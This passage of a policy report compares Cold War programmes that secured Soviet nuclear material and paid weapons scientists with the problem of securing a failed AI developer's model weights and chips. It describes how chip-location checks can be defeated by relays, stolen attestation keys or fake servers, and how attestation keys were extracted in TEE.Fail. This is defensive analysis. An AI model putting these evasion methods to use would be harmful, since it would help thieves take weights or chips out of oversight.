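GAO finished this review before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which has made renewed cooperation even less likely.

### Was it worth the money?

Representative Duncan Hunter cited the fuel plant as a sign of how much the programme could waste. A more serious criticism is that the Americans did best at the sites Russia was willing to let them enter, while much of the most dangerous material was at other sites.

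Defenders can answer that the two failed plants cost less than 4 percent of the $5.1 billion that Congress had given the Pentagon's programme by 2003. By 2012 the programme had helped eliminate 768 land-based missiles, 651 submarine missiles and 155 bombers. The Congressional Research Service lists about $2.4 billion for this work, or roughly $1.5 million for each missile or bomber, though the money also paid for destroying silos and submarines. GAO thought these projects went well because both countries had already agreed on the goals in the START treaty and because Russia gave the Americans fairly open access.

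Russia would have had to destroy some of these weapons under the treaty anyway, so the Americans can't take credit for destroying all of them. American help probably made the work faster and more certain at a time when Russia was short of money.

Site security also looks cheap for what it protected. The Energy Department's $1.3 billion covered about 300 tonnes of material, or roughly $4,300 a kilogram. At that rate, protecting 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for a bomb, cost about $108,000. The United States had offered nearly four times as much per kilogram for Ulba's uranium. But that purchase removed the uranium for good, while somebody has to keep paying to guard the material in Russia.

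Defenders sometimes also point out that no terrorist has set off a nuclear bomb. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because such an attack was probably unlikely in any given year even without the programme. Suppose that the yearly chance was 2 percent without the programme and 1 percent with it. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem. The chance of 20 years without an attack would be:

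- Without the programme: 0.98^20 = 67 percent
- With the programme: 0.99^20 = 82 percent

Twenty years without an incident would be likely whether the programme had halved the risk or done nothing. Someone who started out thinking those two possibilities equally likely should now be about 55 percent confident that it had halved the risk.

Nuclear material could also have been stolen without an attack. In January 2007, news media reported that Georgia had caught a Russian citizen trying to sell about 100 grams of highly enriched uranium. Staff at a site with poor records from the early 1990s might never learn that material had gone missing before the Americans arrived.

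Reviews of the sites are better evidence. In 1999 and 2000 a team of specialists from American nuclear laboratories assessed 30 Russian sites and concluded that the new systems were reducing the risk of theft at 22 of them. The systems had made little or no difference so far at six sites, and it was too early to tell at the other two. The specialists worked mostly from documents and interviews and generally did not visit the sites, but GAO's own visits broadly supported their findings. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had developed a way to monitor 30 features of each system over time, but the Energy Department decided that it was too complicated to use.

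## Paying weapons scientists to stay

Fences and alarms could protect Russia's uranium, but not the knowledge of the people who had built weapons with it. When the Soviet Union broke up, it had between 30,000 and 75,000 senior scientists who had worked on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles to carry them. Many took large pay cuts or lost their government work. The United States and its allies feared that some would sell their skills to terrorists or to countries such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea, so they paid the scientists to do peaceful research.

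The fear had some basis. In March 1992, Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a biological weapons institute at Obolensk, near Moscow, was desperate for work and offered his services to the Chinese embassy, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. He reportedly got no response. About 300 scientists from the Soviet biological weapons organisation Biopreparat emigrated, and nobody knows how many went to countries that wanted such weapons.

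Most weapons scientists who needed money seem to have found it legally. In *Swords into Market Shares*, Schweitzer (2000) wrote that few had sold secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. But a foreign weapons programme might need only a few good specialists, and they could also teach foreign students without leaving home. In 1998, Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg, citing national security (Parrish and Robinson 2000).

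### How the grants worked

In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. A year later the United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine agreed to open a similar centre in Kyiv. To get a grant, a team of scientists submitted a research proposal to their own government, which had to approve the project and certify that the senior members had weapons expertise.

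GAO reported in 2001 that US agencies reviewed about 1,000 proposals a year. They checked whether the institute had worrying foreign ties, asked American scientists to judge the research, and generally rejected teams in which fewer than half the members were senior weapons scientists. They also looked for military uses and, for example, turned down a proposal for a rocket to launch several satellites at once because it could also have launched several warheads. There was not enough money for all the good proposals. Before a March 2001 meeting, the State Department found 92 of 148 proposals acceptable and funded 31.

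The centres paid scientists into their personal bank accounts, which made it harder for an institute to keep the money. Senior scientists got $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average worker earned about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. Fifty days of grant work therefore paid a senior scientist at least $1,000, roughly what an average Russian earned in a year.

Staff from the centres visited each project at least once, checked timesheets and interviewed scientists in private. They had to give the institute 20 to 35 days' notice, and they had no right to investigate what the scientists did during the rest of the year.

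The US Energy Department started its own programme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, in 1994. The programme also paid scientists for peaceful research, but its long-term aim was to create permanent private-sector jobs. In its later projects, a US national laboratory and an American company worked with each institute, and the company had to match the government's contribution in cash, staff time or equipment.

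### How many scientists, and how soon

GAO's figures show how many senior scientists worked on US-funded projects at the two centres each year:

| 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 114 | 333 | 1,792 | 3,705 | 5,187 | 6,824 | 6,544 |

The centres reached almost nobody in the first four years after the collapse, when the need was probably greatest. Some institute directors told GAO that about half their staff had left within two years, though most who left were junior scientists, technicians and support staff.

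A private foundation funded by the financier George Soros moved faster. In 1993 it began giving emergency grants of $500 to scientists who had published at least three papers since 1988. Anyone could quickly check whether a scientist qualified, but qualifying didn't depend on knowing anything about weapons.

By the end of 2000, the US-funded projects had employed about 9,700 senior scientists, or 13 to 32 percent of the estimated total. Most worked on them part-time, and in 2000 three-quarters put in 100 days or fewer. By early 2010, the Moscow centre had awarded $836.5 million to 2,702 projects involving more than 70,000 scientists of all ranks, according to the Congressional Research Service. The awards averaged about $12,000 per scientist, including equipment and overheads.

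These totals count the people the programmes paid, including scientists who would never have sold anything, so they don't measure how many sales the money prevented.

### Would they have gone?

Deborah Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reports that about a fifth said they would consider working in a "rogue" state. Half the sample had received Western grants. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a 2004 lecture by Ball, reports that 12 percent of the grant recipients would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, compared with 25 percent of the others.

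This survey is the best evidence that the grants worked, because it compares scientists who got them with scientists who did not. But those who won Western grants may already have had more contacts in the West and better careers to lose. The State Department's science centre programme also paid for the survey, so some respondents may have guessed which answer the funders wanted. And scientists who would consider a job abroad might never take one, and the job might not involve weapons.

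Russia's atomic energy ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey missed many of the people who knew most about nuclear weapons. Among the scientists it reached, those with weapons experience were no more or less willing to move than the rest.

Even if the grants caused the whole difference, 12 percent of the 9,700 senior scientists, or nearly 1,200 people, would still have been possible sellers.

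### Who received the money

By 2007 the Energy Department said its programme had paid more than 16,770 people and helped create 2,790 long-term private jobs. GAO checked both figures that year. It selected 207 of the 929 projects and could get complete payment information for 97, covering 6,453 people. Of these people, 3,472 (54 percent) claimed no weapons experience, and they received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid. At least 972 of the participants were born in 1970 or later, so they were probably too young to have worked on Soviet weapons.

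The 54 percent figure may not hold for the whole programme, because GAO did not choose the projects at random. Some scientists may also have hidden their weapons experience. After auditors found that 90 percent of the participants in one project had no such experience, officials at the American laboratory in charge insisted that the Russians were under orders not to discuss it. But GAO found that the project's leader and other scientists had been free to declare their weapons experience.

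American officials could also mistakenly identify scientists as former weapons researchers. One official was confident that a $250,000 project supported former biological weapons scientists, but the Russian project leader told GAO that the institute had never done such work. The department cancelled the project that month.

The job figures were also unreliable. Nearly a third of the 2,790 jobs were part-time, and an institute that had reported 350 jobs could confirm at most 160. An official at one American company had estimated its job total by dividing its spending at the institutes by an average salary.

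GAO's review is strong evidence that the department targeted its money badly, but it does not show whether the other 46 percent would have sold their skills without the grants.

### Subsidies, exit plans and Russia's withdrawal

Critics also complained that the United States was helping to keep weapons institutes open. Scientists with grants from the Moscow centre could spend the rest of the year on nuclear weapons research for Russia. The State Department replied that it meant the grants to supplement the scientists' salaries, not replace them, and it tightened its audits to make sure the money went to the approved projects.

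Audits can't fully answer this criticism, because a grant that tops up a designer's salary makes it easier for the institute to keep that designer. But the grants were largely meant to keep designers in Russia, since the United States worried much more about Iran hiring them. This defense is weaker for biology. In 2000 GAO warned that expanding research grants could sustain Russia's biological weapons laboratories and their scientists' skills, according to the National Academies' *GAO Reports*.

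The Arms Control Association's *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* reports that some US lawmakers asked whether the Energy Department was indirectly helping Iran, because some institutes it supported supplied expertise for Iran's nuclear power plant at Bushehr.

The Energy Department also had no plan for ending its programme. By 2007, officials at 14 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes where GAO conducted interviews said they paid salaries regularly and saw little danger of scientists moving to countries of concern. Unlike the State Department, the Energy Department had no criteria for when an institute no longer needed help, and it was still funding 35 projects at 17 institutes that met the State Department's criteria. It had also expanded the programme into Iraq and Libya.

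The department answered that Russia's economic recovery was uneven and that foreign governments might still recruit particular specialists. Officials at Lawrence Livermore defended paying younger scientists on the grounds that older ones could teach them about weapons. That is true, but the same argument would justify paying almost anyone at a weapons institute indefinitely. The department accepted eight of GAO's eleven recommendations but refused to reassess whether it still needed the programme, saying it had already done so.

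On August 11, 2010, President Dmitri Medvedev announced that Russia would leave the Moscow centre, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*. The centre later moved to Kazakhstan. Russia's withdrawal probably mattered less than it would have in 1994, because Russia could by then pay its own scientists, but the United States lost a regular source of contact with them.

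### The staff a failed AI developer would need

Unlike Soviet weapons scientists, AI researchers can find legal, well-paid work at many companies. Character.AI had 86 full-time employees at the end of September 2026. By October 13, the day after it filed for bankruptcy, 66 of them had accepted jobs at Disney (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*). The company had 18 employees left and expected only 8 to stay until the end of the bankruptcy case, though it still had about $59.4 million in the bank.

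Few engineers with an offer from Disney would risk prison by selling weights. The greater danger in a bankruptcy is that the people guarding the weights all leave within days. In the first few weeks, a developer would most need:

- the administrators of the system that stores the encryption keys
- the engineers who can shut off the accounts of people who leave
- the cloud engineers who know where the copies and backups are
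- the staff who monitor the alarms and respond to break-ins
- someone with authority to give the cloud company instructions and pay its bills

Having two people for each job, in case one leaves, requires a team of ten. If each earns $500,000 a year, paying them double for the first three months would cost $2.5 million.

Some of these people may be fairly junior, so a company that gives bonuses only to its best-known researchers would miss them. The Energy Department had to rely largely on scientists' own statements about their past, but an AI developer can check its access records to see who uses the keys, preferably before it gets into trouble.

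The people who could help someone rebuild the model are mostly researchers who know which training data and settings worked and which expensive experiments failed. A bankrupt company has little chance of keeping them. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

A researcher who moves to another leading developer does little harm to security, because that company can probably build a similar model anyway. California, home to many AI developers, refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements. Trade secret law still forbids researchers to take files or use confidential methods, but it is hard to prove what knowledge someone has taken with them. Export controls may also bar researchers from sharing controlled technology with a foreign employer.

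The government should worry more about people who have no good offer of legal work. An engineer on an H-1B work visa, for example, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave the United States. Giving engineers from a failed frontier developer more time would cost almost nothing.

### Retention bonuses in bankruptcy

A bankrupt company can offer staff extra money to stay, but Congress restricted this in 2005 after failing companies had paid their executives large bonuses. Section 503(c) of the Bankruptcy Code is strictest for "insiders", mainly directors, officers and others who control the company. A judge can approve a bonus for an insider to stay only if all of these are true:

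- The insider has a genuine job offer from another business at the same pay or more.
- The insider's services are essential to the survival of the business.
- The bonus is at most ten times the average similar payment to non-management employees that year. If there were none, the limit is 25 percent of any similar payment to the insider the year before.

A head of security at a frontier developer could easily get the job offer. Showing that the business depends on them is harder if it is about to close no matter who stays. The weights still need guarding in the meantime, so Congress should add an exception for staff who protect dangerous property.

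Most of the ten-person team would probably not be insiders. Bonuses for non-insiders that fall outside the company's normal practice only have to be "justified by the facts and circumstances of the case". Judges often approve modest plans for ordinary employees, though creditors or the US Trustee may object. An impressive job title does not by itself make someone an insider, but it may lead to a dispute over whether they are one.

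Companies can also pay insiders for meeting difficult targets, which judges usually treat more leniently than paying them to stay. A head of security could earn a bonus for completing the inventory of weights, handing over the keys, and getting an outside expert to confirm that the old copies are gone. These targets would also give the payments a clear end point, which the Energy Department's programme never had.

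The company could also pay the bonuses before filing for bankruptcy, on condition that anyone who leaves early repays them. A trustee might later sue to recover an insider's bonus if the company got too little in return.

The developer should file for bankruptcy while it can still meet its payroll. Unpaid wages from the 180 days before the filing have priority over most other debts, but only up to $17,150 a person. An engineer on $500,000 a year earns that in less than two weeks, and might have to wait for the rest with the ordinary creditors.

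In a Chapter 7 bankruptcy, the trustee can hire a few former employees if the estate has the cash, but no court can order them to come back. This is another reason for a developer to put money in a trust in advance.

If a host state collapses, the local data centre staff may be more like the Soviet scientists of 1992, with no wages, few other employers and families they can't easily move. In 1992 Congress set aside 750 visas for former Soviet weapons scientists. A few dozen visas would probably cover everyone at one site with access to the weights, and their families, but the government would have to issue them before an armed group arrived.

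## Finding every copy and every chip

An emergency team trying to secure a failed developer's model would first need a list of every copy of the weights. The engineers who remember where the copies are may already have left, so the team would have to work mostly from records. It would also need to locate the chips, especially if a host state had lost control of a data centre.

### The copies of one model

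The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer's main model has one trillion parameters and takes up one terabyte. The developer trained it for 100 days and kept one checkpoint a day. The model now serves customers on 16,000 chips at three cloud companies. Each running copy needs 16 chips, so the chips' memory alone holds 1,000 copies.

| Place | Copies | Best record of them | What the record could miss |
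|---|---|---|---|
| Training storage | 100 checkpoints | Storage logs | Checkpoints moved to another account |
| Serving clusters | 1,000 in memory, more on local drives | Cloud bills | Failed drives that staff removed |
| Backups | 3 | Backup schedules | Automatic copies of the backups |
| Fine-tuned versions | 30 | Training job records | Abandoned experiments under other names |
| Licensee and outside evaluator | 6 | Contracts | Copies they made for their own suppliers |
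| Staff machines | 2 | Download logs | Copies on portable drives |

Copies in memory disappear when the power goes off, so the files on drives matter more. Checkpoints are fairly easy to notice because they usually include the optimizer state as well as the weights, which makes them large. At 12 to 14 terabytes each, 100 of them would fill more than a petabyte and cost a lot to store.

### Rebuilding the list

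The team should begin by asking every cloud company to keep the developer's accounts open and stop deleting old logs. Bills and contracts then show which companies to contact and who had a right to the files, but not what those companies or their employees did with the files.

Storage logs can show which accounts created, read or copied a file, if logging was on. Amazon's cloud, for example, keeps a 90-day history of administrative actions by default, but it does not record individual file downloads unless the customer turns that on. Even a complete log covers only the storage system. It might show that an engineer downloaded the weights to a laptop, but not that the engineer then copied them to a portable drive.

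RAND pointed out that most uses of the weights don't require unrestricted access to the full file. If a developer lets only a few accounts read the full file, the team has far fewer downloads to check.

Key-use records show when a machine requested the key that decrypts the weights. A request from an unfamiliar account could lead the team to a server that no one had listed. But anyone who has decrypted the file once can make any number of unencrypted copies, and the records won't reveal them because using them doesn't require the key.

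The team can also search for the files themselves by their hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, 32 bytes long in the common SHA-256 method. Two files with the same hash are identical for all practical purposes, so the team can recognise a renamed copy. At one gigabyte per second, hashing the model takes about 17 minutes. Searching 10 petabytes of storage at that speed would take one machine 116 days, but 1,000 machines could do it in under three hours.

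Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so searching for exact matches misses fine-tuned versions, files split up differently, and copies rounded to fewer bits to save space. The team could find many of these by comparing the weights themselves, because a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to the original's. An encrypted copy looks like random data, so the team could only record large unexplained files and look for the keys to decrypt them.

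Two independent searches give a rough idea of how many copies are still missing. Suppose that one group works from storage logs and finds 40 stored copies, while another works from key-use records and finds 30. If 24 copies are on both lists:

- Copies found by at least one group: 40 + 30 − 24 = 46
- Estimated total: 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

The second group found 24 of the first group's 40 copies, or 60 percent. If the 30 copies it found are also 60 percent of all copies, there are 50 in total. The two groups found 46 different copies between them, so about four are still missing. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way. The method assumes that the two searches are independent and that every copy is about equally easy to find, so it works better for forgotten copies than for stolen ones.

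### Why weighing works for uranium but not for weights

A plant that starts the year with 600 kilograms of uranium, ships 100 and has 480 left is missing 20. The manager can discover this without knowing who took the uranium or where it went, although measurement errors can hide a small theft.

Copying weights leaves no such gap. However many copies the team finds, it cannot prove that there are no others, because it can never search every drive in the world.

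The closest substitute for weighing is to measure how much data leaves the machines that store the model. If those machines have sent out only 100 gigabytes since training began, nobody has taken a complete copy of a one-terabyte model over the network. A thief could shrink the model by rounding its weights, but probably not to a tenth of its size without ruining it. This method works only if the developer has metered the traffic from the beginning and controls who can remove drives. The machines that answer customers need separate meters, because a busy service can send out terabytes of ordinary text.

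The team should therefore give the court or government a list of known copies, along with the dates and systems its logs cover. It should not certify that the list is complete.

### Chips on paper, from above and in person

Chips are more like uranium than model weights are, because a stolen chip leaves an empty slot. Chips are also harder to hide in large numbers.

Sales records are the obvious place to start when looking for chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that Nvidia sells through server builders and a few big distributors, which supply many small resellers. The records are therefore much better for the first buyer than for later ones, and smugglers can forge them. In October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a California server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers reached China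 through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork.

Satellite images and power bills can reveal a large data centre. A 200-megawatt site like the first stage of Stargate UAE needs substations and cooling equipment that are visible from above. The two servers needed to run a stolen copy use only about as much power as 17 American homes, so nobody would find them in satellite images.

Inspectors can visit and compare serial numbers with their records, but they can be fooled too. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men filled a site with non-working replica servers carrying copied serial-number stickers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment runs.

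They also suggest requiring an owner to send in randomly chosen chips, perhaps to a US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. The inspector would not need to travel, and a chip that had left the country would probably arrive late or not at all. Video inspections are cheaper than visits, but an owner might fake the video with AI, so inspectors should ask staff to do unexpected things on camera.

### How timing limits a chip's distance

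Many recent data-centre chips contain a secret key they can use to sign a statement of their identity and software, a process called attestation. This shows which chip is answering, but not where it is. To locate the chip, a "landmark" server at a known location sends it a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds:

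- 10 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 5 milliseconds, or 0.005 seconds, each way
- 0.005 seconds × 200,000 kilometres per second = 1,000 kilometres

The chip is therefore at most 1,000 kilometres from the landmark, and probably much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and the equipment needs time to respond. Repeating the measurement from other landmarks gives a circle around each one, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

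*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 report, called this kind of tracking highly feasible but fairly imprecise. More recent tests show precision depends heavily on having a landmark nearby. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) used public internet probes to estimate where rented machines were. In one test, the smallest circle bounding a machine's possible location had a radius of 3,168 kilometres, and they couldn't rule out Reykjavik for a machine that was supposed to be in Sofia.

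They did much better with an Nvidia B200. The nearest probe got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which meant the machine was within 79 kilometres. Together, 168 probes placed it within 44 kilometres of the data centre where its provider said it was. The test of an older V100, which had fewer probes nearby, placed it within 270 kilometres of its stated location. Both tests rejected all 11 false locations.

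These results are impressive for a cheap method, but the provider wasn't trying to cheat. The B200 probes timed the host computer's network connection rather than a signed reply from the chip, so a dishonest provider could have answered them with an ordinary computer at the claimed site.

### Delays, relays and stolen keys

An owner can easily delay a chip's replies, so a slow reply is not evidence that the chip has moved. A delay enlarges the circle around the landmark in which the chip could be, but it cannot make a distant chip look close.

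Alpay and Alpay say that an owner can only lengthen the delay, while Avellar and Grunewald warn that fast private lines can also shorten it. Both are right in a sense, because a private fibre line can't beat the speed of light in fibre but can beat the ordinary internet routes a checker may have used to set the normal delay. Signals travel faster still over radio links and hollow fibre, at nearly 300,000 kilometres per second. A cautious checker would use that speed, which raises the distance limit for a 10-millisecond delay to 1,500 kilometres.

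In a relay attack, a machine near the landmark passes the challenge to a distant chip and returns the chip's signed answer. This adds about one millisecond for every 100 kilometres, so a strict time limit can expose it. But response times also vary without a relay, and a relay can go undetected if its added delay fits within the checker's allowance for that variation.

In *5G CATS*, Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem for chips that answer over a mobile network. With ordinary 5G, the allowance for delay was about 39 milliseconds, enough to hide a relay of almost 4,000 kilometres. A special low-delay 5G service cut the allowance to 2.6 milliseconds, enough to hide a relay of 260 kilometres. Their design needs a radio inside the chip's package, so it would not help with chips already in use.

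Stolen keys are worse because they make the timing check useless. If someone extracts a chip's key, an ordinary computer beside the landmark can answer for the chip while it runs on another continent. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) warns that someone with physical access and laboratory equipment might be able to extract a key.

They propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. In a test of 24 Nvidia H200 chips, their program identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time from one run and every time from the better of two runs. They have not yet shown that a chip's fingerprint stays the same after the chip is moved or restarted.

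Each run took about 2.9 seconds, which is extremely slow for measuring distance. A 1 percent variation in running time, or 29 milliseconds, could hide a distance of 2,900 kilometres. The method is currently more useful for checking a chip's identity than its location.

### Location checks in late 2026

Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Customers choose whether to use it, and Rajaraman and colleagues note that an operator can disable or remove the software. It could help an honest company find its own chips, but it would be of little use against someone who had seized them.

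The main proposal in Congress is the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have some way of showing whether anyone has diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, explains that the Commerce Department could choose among several methods, including inspections and timing checks, and would have up to a year to require one. The original bill allowed 180 days. Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, because surprise inspections are more likely to catch smugglers.

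The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes an H100 demonstration, which also suggests that basic timing checks are feasible but does not show that they would stop a determined smuggler.

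In early December, Congress was still considering whether to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip-security bills in its annual defence bill. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Even if the act passes, its location requirement would cover only chips abroad, so it would not help locate a bankrupt developer's chips in Texas.

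The Commerce Department has tightened its rules on who can use chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent company, in China or certain other countries. Data centres and exporters must investigate their customers, including who owns them.

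Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The measure accounts for both a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. Data centres that work as one system count together. A centre already above the threshold needs a licence within 90 days to keep serving those customers.

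These customer records would help a rescue team find out who had been using a data centre and perhaps who had weights there. But the same rule formally removed the Biden administration's unenforced export category for model weights. Licences under that category could have given the government a partial list of copies abroad.

### Privacy, sovereignty and new targets

Timing checks reveal a chip's rough location but not the data it is processing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a 2025 proposal, would reveal even less by having the chip measure its own position and prove only that it is in a permitted area. This would suit customers worried about privacy, but it would be less helpful in an emergency, when the team needs to know where the chip is.

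Sovereignty is harder to deal with, since a government may reasonably dislike having another country monitor its data centres, even if the checks can't shut anything down. Transformer reports that Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and that critics fear tracking could drive foreign customers to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* notes that the bill says it does not require kill switches. That should reassure some buyers, but a later law could require more.

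The checking system would also be a target. An intruder who controlled a landmark server could falsify its measurements, and a central register of chips would be useful to thieves or an enemy choosing what to bomb. The locations of the largest data centres are mostly public already, so listing the small ones is the greater risk.

Cost is a weaker objection. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers, with inspections costing extra. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, considers the overall cost manageable but warns that supporters have given too little attention to the method's weaknesses. It recommends using timing checks to find suspicious cases and then sending inspectors.

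### Who would run the search?

After a bankruptcy, the cloud companies are probably best placed to search for copies, because they still have staff, billing records and whatever logs exist. The trustee or the developer's remaining managers could authorise the search. But each cloud company can search only its own systems, so somebody would have to combine the results and contact the licensees. A court-appointed examiner working with a good security firm could do this.

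Responders would have to improvise much of the search for copies of the weights and the chips that could run them. *AI Security Priorities* ranks plans for responding to AI security incidents third among the most cost-effective work still to be done. Developers could make the search much easier by sending copies of their logs to an outside custodian every day, before anything goes wrong.

For chips, CSET recommends that a certified third party run the landmark servers and that a single organisation track where every chip should be, even after several sales. Tracking would be useful in a bankruptcy, where an auction might scatter the chips among dozens of buyers. Avellar and Grunewald would let accredited private auditors do many of the inspections, but the United States has no system for accrediting them yet.

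If a host state collapsed, landmark servers in neighbouring countries could keep working without its regulators. But the chips would have to respond to the servers automatically. In the procedure that Avellar and Grunewald describe, the US government asks the exporter or owner to start each check, and the owner's staff might have fled.

Timing checks also require a chip to be switched on and connected. From outside the country, a power cut and a theft would look the same at first, because the chips would stop responding in both cases. A register of serial numbers would still help police recognise stolen chips offered for sale, and timing checks might locate any that came back online. Neither would find a group running a stolen model on two servers with no internet connection.

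## Locking and destroying weights

No search is certain to find every copy of a model, so it helps if any missed copies are encrypted. A developer that has encrypted its weights well mainly has to control the keys, which are few and small. But a model can't run on encrypted weights with today's ordinary methods, so some machine has to decrypt them, and the developer has to trust that machine.

### Decrypting weights only inside attested hardware

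Many recent processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents are hidden from the rest of the machine and from its administrators. Running software this way is known as confidential computing. In 2024 RAND recommended decrypting weights only inside such an environment, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes an arrangement that works roughly like this:

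1. The developer gives the cloud company an encrypted model and the software to run it.
2. The cloud company starts the software in a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one.
3. The hardware signs a statement of what it is running (attestation).
4. A key-release service checks the statement and sends the key only if everything matches.
5. The protected machine decrypts the weights and starts answering customers.

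The fourth step matters most in a collapse. If the key-release service is in another country, the developer can refuse to send the key, and whoever restarts the captured servers will have only encrypted files. The service should also check the server's location by timing its responses, because attestation doesn't show where the server is.

This protection now slows large models only slightly when the software is configured well. Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models with and without it on one server in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. With the protection on, a large model ran about 1.5 percent slower on four chips and about 3 percent slower on eight. Training lost 10 to 13 percent of its speed, and badly configured software lost 30 to 40 percent. They measured only speed, not whether the protection would stop an attacker.

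Older chips protect weights less than newer ones. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's H100 does not encrypt its own memory or the direct links between chips, while the next generation encrypts both. Most current work is on finished models, so training checkpoints may get less protection.

### What a running model still exposes

Someone who controls the building can attack the hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that chipmakers gave up some resistance to physical attacks for speed and a larger protected memory. The processor encrypts identical data in identical ways, so an attacker who taps the wires to the memory can look for repeats and work out secrets.

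In 2025, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the keys that processors use to sign attestations, in an attack called TEE.Fail. With such a key, an attacker could forge the statement in step 3 and receive the model's key on an unprotected computer. The risk is modest in a guarded American data centre but serious in a building that a militia has taken. The developer should therefore stop sending keys to a site it no longer controls, even if the site's signed statements look valid.

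Software flaws could also expose the weights. *AI Security Priorities* warns that even the best of these systems depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one could be enough. Even without a flaw, an engineer who decides which software the key-release service accepts could approve a version that copies the weights out, so at least two people should have to approve each change.

### Secure weight modules

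*AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, proposes a sturdier device called a secure weight module, a sealed unit that would store the weights and do all the computing on them. Companies already protect encryption keys with similar devices, called hardware security modules, which sign or decrypt data on request without revealing the key.

A weight module would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions. The weights would go into a store that accepts data only once, separate from the memory for prompts and answers. Fixed circuits would connect the two, so no command could copy the weights out. A separate monitor would watch for invalid operations, and sensors would trigger the erasure of secrets if they detected tampering.

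The full module is probably several years from production. Leading firms estimate that making hardware tamper-resistant against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years, and FIPS 140-3, the US standard for security modules, was not written with such attackers in mind. Engineers still need a chip that does only inference (running a finished model) and a way to update the device without weakening its security. The agenda's suggested target is a slowdown of less than 10 percent.

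Even a perfect module would not stop distillation, because its answers reveal something about the model. An armed group could also keep using a captured module without extracting the weights, so the module would need a key that the developer can withdraw.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* describes a more extreme option of building the weights permanently into a chip's transistors. The owner could then count models by counting chips. But erasing a model would mean destroying its chip, and the developer would presumably still have the files it used to design the chip.

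### Overwriting, erasing and burning drives

The main US guidance on erasing storage is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), which replaced a 2014 version that September. NIST is the federal standards agency. It wrote the guidance for federal agencies, and companies can follow it voluntarily. Chandramouli and Hibbard, its authors, described three methods in their July 2025 draft:

| Method | How it works | What it should defeat | Main limitation |
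|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrite everything a user can reach, or reset the device | Simple recovery tools | Can miss spare areas of a drive |
| Purge | Use the drive's built-in erase commands or destroy its encryption key | The best laboratories | Depends on the maker having built the feature correctly |
| Destroy | Burn, melt or disintegrate the drive | The best laboratories | Needs access to the drive |

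Overwriting a flash drive may not erase everything on it. The drive might have 1,024 gigabytes of storage but let the user reach only 900, and it moves data around to spread the wear, so old weights can survive in the part the user can't reach. Overwriting many times doesn't solve this. Some older procedures called for up to 39 passes, but the draft advises against this because the extra passes add very little protection.

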